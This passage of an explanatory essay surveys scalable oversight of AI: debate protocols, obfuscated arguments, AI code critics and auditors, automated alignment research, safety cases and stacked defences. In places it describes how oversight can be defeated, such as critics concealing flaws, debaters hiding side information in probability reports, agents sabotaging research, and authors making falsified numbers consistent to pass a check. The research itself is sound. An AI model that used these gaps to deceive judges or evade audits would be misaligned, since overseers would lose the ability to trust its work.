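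An exact specification isn't always enough either. Deeb and Roger define unlearning precisely, as the weights revealing nothing about the forgotten fact, but nobody knows how to prove that a large model meets this definition once it has learned the fact.

Narrow guarantees are still worth having when they rule out the worst outcomes, and they leave less for testers to cover. But an agent must be allowed to take some actions to do useful work. If it may write code, it can write code with a subtle flaw, and no rule about payments, connections or data flow will distinguish that code from an honest attempt.

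## Using the asymmetry to oversee AI work

Somebody therefore has to review the code, and the model that wrote it may be a better programmer than the reviewer. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people, or weaker models they trust, can supervise AI systems that surpass them at a task. Many of its methods rely on the fact that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Few people would have noticed the signed integer in the first XFS patch, but most C programmers could confirm the problem once Wang had pointed it out. The argument runs:

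1. A weak judge can cheaply check a specific flaw that someone points out.
2. If a piece of work has a flaw, a trained critic will find it and report it.
3. So work that survives the critic is probably sound.

The conclusion is a claim of absence that rests on a failed search. When the critic reports nothing, the judge has nothing to check, so everything depends on how reliably the critic finds and reports flaws. Let f be the chance that the work is flawed, and c the chance that the critic reports a flaw if there is one. If the critic never raises a false alarm, the chance that the work is flawed after a clean review is

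f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + 1 − f)

Suppose f, the chance that a piece of work is flawed, is 20%. If a critic that catches 99% of flawed work reports no flaw, that chance falls to 0.25%. It falls to 11% if the critic catches half of flawed work, and only to 18% if it catches a tenth. A critic that finds a flaw and conceals it has the same effect as one that misses it.

Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* quotes Schneier on the same problem in security: "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." An expert's failure to break a system is evidence of its security only if the expert has broken other systems. Developers can establish a similar track record for an AI critic by planting flaws and counting how many it finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

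### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to criticise each other:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will learn to tell the truth because an opponent would expose a lie. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say experiments must test for each kind of question.

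One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test many. Alice claims there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are really 18. The rules make her give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it |
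|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 18 | 19 | 11 + 8 |
| 32–63 | 7 | 8 | 4 + 4 |
| 48–63 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 |
| 56–63 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 60–63 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 62–63 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 63 | 0 | 1 | none |

Alice now has to claim that 63 is prime. The judge sees that it is 7 × 9, so Alice loses. The judge has checked six additions and one number. A range of 2^60 numbers would take only 60 rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes universal claims. If Alice says that a network always obeys a rule, Bob can refute her by naming one input that breaks it. If he names none, the judge can conclude that she is right, because the proof assumes that Bob, with unlimited computing power, never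 misses such an input.

The paper also reports a small experiment in which an image classifier had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could refute Alice because he knew the true count for every range. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

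Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and says that there are none below X and none above it. A quick test shows the honest debater that the number is not prime, so at least one of these statements is false. But to say which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factors are, and a debater who could tell which was false for any X could factor the number.

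The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Spot checks don't help the judge much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds the error 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why nobody should expect to find the error. In the physics debates, they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

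*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she scores more the larger Bob's error is. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

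Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor, when one does. If neither debater knows which, Bob can give each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true while still saying that one of them is false. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, Alice scores little, and her argument fails even though nobody has found the error.

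Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can score well in this game if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is *stable*. They also proved that Bob always has a strategy that keeps a dishonest Alice's average score low and needs only a limited amount of computing relative to hers. An argument is stable if, for some small number ρ, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

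If an argument needs all q of its smaller claims to be true, its ρ is q, and the theorem guarantees no saving over checking the whole argument. An argument that a program has no flaws is of this kind if it relies on every part having no flaws. The limit on Bob's computing also contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims per level and about a billion for ten.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

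A correct verdict also covers only the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a debater reports a probability at each step and loses only if the error exceeds a set tolerance. The debater can adjust its reports within that tolerance to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Each adjustment conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

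### What AI critics catch and miss

A critic can catch more flaws simply by raising more complaints. When OpenAI tested a code critic, contractors inserted bugs into programs and rated whether the critic found them. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, note that long critiques covering many points tend to do better on such ratings, so the contractors also recorded nitpicks and bugs that the critic had made up.

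OpenAI now reviews all its own code changes with an AI system that deliberately misses some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, noisy reviewers don't get used. They want each comment to be worth making, which depends on

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

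Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth making only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. A reviewer that follows this rule won't mention a bug it thinks is 30% likely, so it may suspect bugs even when it reports none.

Developers revised their code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by AI, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook some of the same problems in both roles. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is correct.

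*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both missed flaws and false alarms. An AI auditor read 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones, and hidden tests determined which were faulty. The faulty programs had all passed a set of visible tests, so their bugs were relatively hard to spot. After eight readings, the auditor had flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. If half of all programs were faulty, a program that the auditor never flagged in eight readings would still have a 45% chance of being faulty.

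Pooling 20 readings from three families of models caught 48% of the faulty programs, but also flagged 36% of the correct ones. All of the readings missed 57 faulty programs. For 44 of these, two AI raters agreed that the written specification did not settle what the program should have done, which makes the fault hard for a critic to find.

A critic can also fail to help because of the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models answer programming and logic problems while weaker models judged the answers. In three of five pairings, the judge did better with a critic than when it heard only from the model defending its answer, accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised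 the criticism without checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the result suggests testing both the critic and the judge before relying on either.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who expect AI oversight to work often argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, checking a password is easier than guessing it, and reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Sceptics reply that this is true of problems in NP because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, producing a solution can be easier than checking it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

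An overseer doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't clear that a program stops, the overseer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works when the programmer is honest, but a dishonest one may write a program that looks clearly fine and isn't. For these cases, defenders of oversight rely on critics to find the flaws and explain them. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants hid malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and the tricks are usually easy to see once someone explains them. A critic who claims to have found a security hole can also prove it by breaking in.

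That is a good case for flaws being easy to check once somebody reports them, but it doesn't show that anybody will. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them partly because reviewers are allowed to miss things. Few people would agree to review a paper if they faced severe punishment for overlooking an error.

Repeatedly finding and fixing flaws also doesn't necessarily lead to a sound system. One fix can undo another, as when a jailbreak patch increases over-refusal. Even if every fix works, the process stops when the critic finds nothing more to object to, and many flaws may remain. Dong eventually collected 40 readings from six families of models, and 32 of the 110 faulty programs went unflagged in all of them.

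Whether finding only some of the flaws is enough depends on how much harm a missed one could do. Tax inspectors can deter fraud by catching a fair share of it, and a critic that finds half the bugs in a website is well worth having. But where one missed flaw could be catastrophic, being able to check reported flaws easily provides little assurance.

### AI-produced alignment research

AI companies hope to use AI to do alignment research, including inventing fixes for models' bad behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried this in August 2026 with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in models with roughly two to seven billion weights.

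For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public tests. The score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results, so a method that did very well on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate test was hidden from them entirely. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved on the original model in the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the results did not generalise, much as with Anthropic's imitation honeypots.

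The best AI method beat the best human one on the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas. But the comparison favours the AI, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

This is much better evidence than a score on the tests the agents were optimising, but it could still miss damage to the model. The researchers checked for damage using a set of school mathematics problems, a test of following instructions, and MMLU. They rejected a method only if the model's score fell by more than chance might explain, so a failure to detect damage counted as a pass. MMLU can also miss over-refusal, as the *PatchBench* repairs showed.

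These ten failures also had good tests to begin with. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because people can often do little more than think about it. Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable, and suggests that in others they could write a scoring guide, let AI researchers optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. But refining the guide is another cycle of finding and fixing flaws, so it is again hard to know when to stop.

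AI critics do not yet judge research designs reliably. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and altered about 2% of each description to introduce a serious flaw. The researchers then asked models which version was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

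Some of the errors may come from how the test was built, since human reviewers judged only an estimated 86% of the pairs valid, and the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. But the task was easier than real review, where reviewers aren't told that one of two nearly identical designs contains a flaw. The models tended to prefer flawed designs that looked specific, open or conventional. One model favoured a design partly because its description openly disclosed a leak of information that should have been withheld. An AI researcher trained to satisfy such a critic could learn to write plausible proposals instead of sound ones.

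### Safety cases

In the methods above, work passes unless somebody finds a flaw. A *safety case* instead requires the developer to present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

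- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent will stay honest while in use.
- The company can tolerate occasional errors.

This is more useful than simply stating that the agent is safe, because reviewers can challenge each claim and see which evidence is missing. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are relevant to the second claim, since debate can reward honesty only if the judge usually picks the right side. But the whole case is less likely to hold than any single claim. If the four claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is about 66%.

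A developer who wants to release a system may also look mainly for evidence in its favour, so someone still has to try to prove the safety case wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe.

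### Stacking imperfect fixes

Developers can also combine several imperfect protections and hope that one catches what another misses. For two layers, the chance that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If each layer fails 10% of the time, the result depends on how much their failures overlap:

| How the failures are related | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
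| A shared cause behind half of each layer's failures | 5.3% |
| Always together | 10% |

Adding the second layer makes the system ten times safer if the layers fail independently, but adds nothing if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) extends the calculation to ten such layers. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently and one in ten if they always fail together.

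In Dong's experiments, a conventional program missed 48 of 140 datasets with planted errors, and an AI auditor missed 75. Both missed 28, close to the 26 or so expected if their misses had been independent. Repeated readings by the same AI auditor were much less useful. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs, and eight readings caught 30%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%.

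Adding reviewers can reinforce a shared mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents, some told to find fault, that unanimously agreed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was real. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. One is debate. Three others train a model on human ratings, on AI ratings, or on the judgements of a weaker model (weak-to-strong). A fifth adjusts the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty. The last two are *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and a new model learns from the combined result. The table shows which conditions Dung and Mai think could make each technique fail.

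| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking no easier than producing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI ratings | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
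| Adjusting activations | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share five weaknesses, so using them together may add little protection. Debate and adjusting activations share only one weakness, bad generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine the two. If checking work is no easier than producing it, four of the seven techniques could fail at once.

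Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. Some are debatable. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A yes also doesn't indicate how likely the failure is, so these entries can't go into the two-layer formula.

Layers that fail independently on ordinary errors may not fail independently against an opponent who knows about them. In another of Dong's experiments, a program checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the run log. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch and none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in all three places. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A dishonest author who knew about the matching program would always make the numbers agree, leaving the auditor as the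 only working layer.
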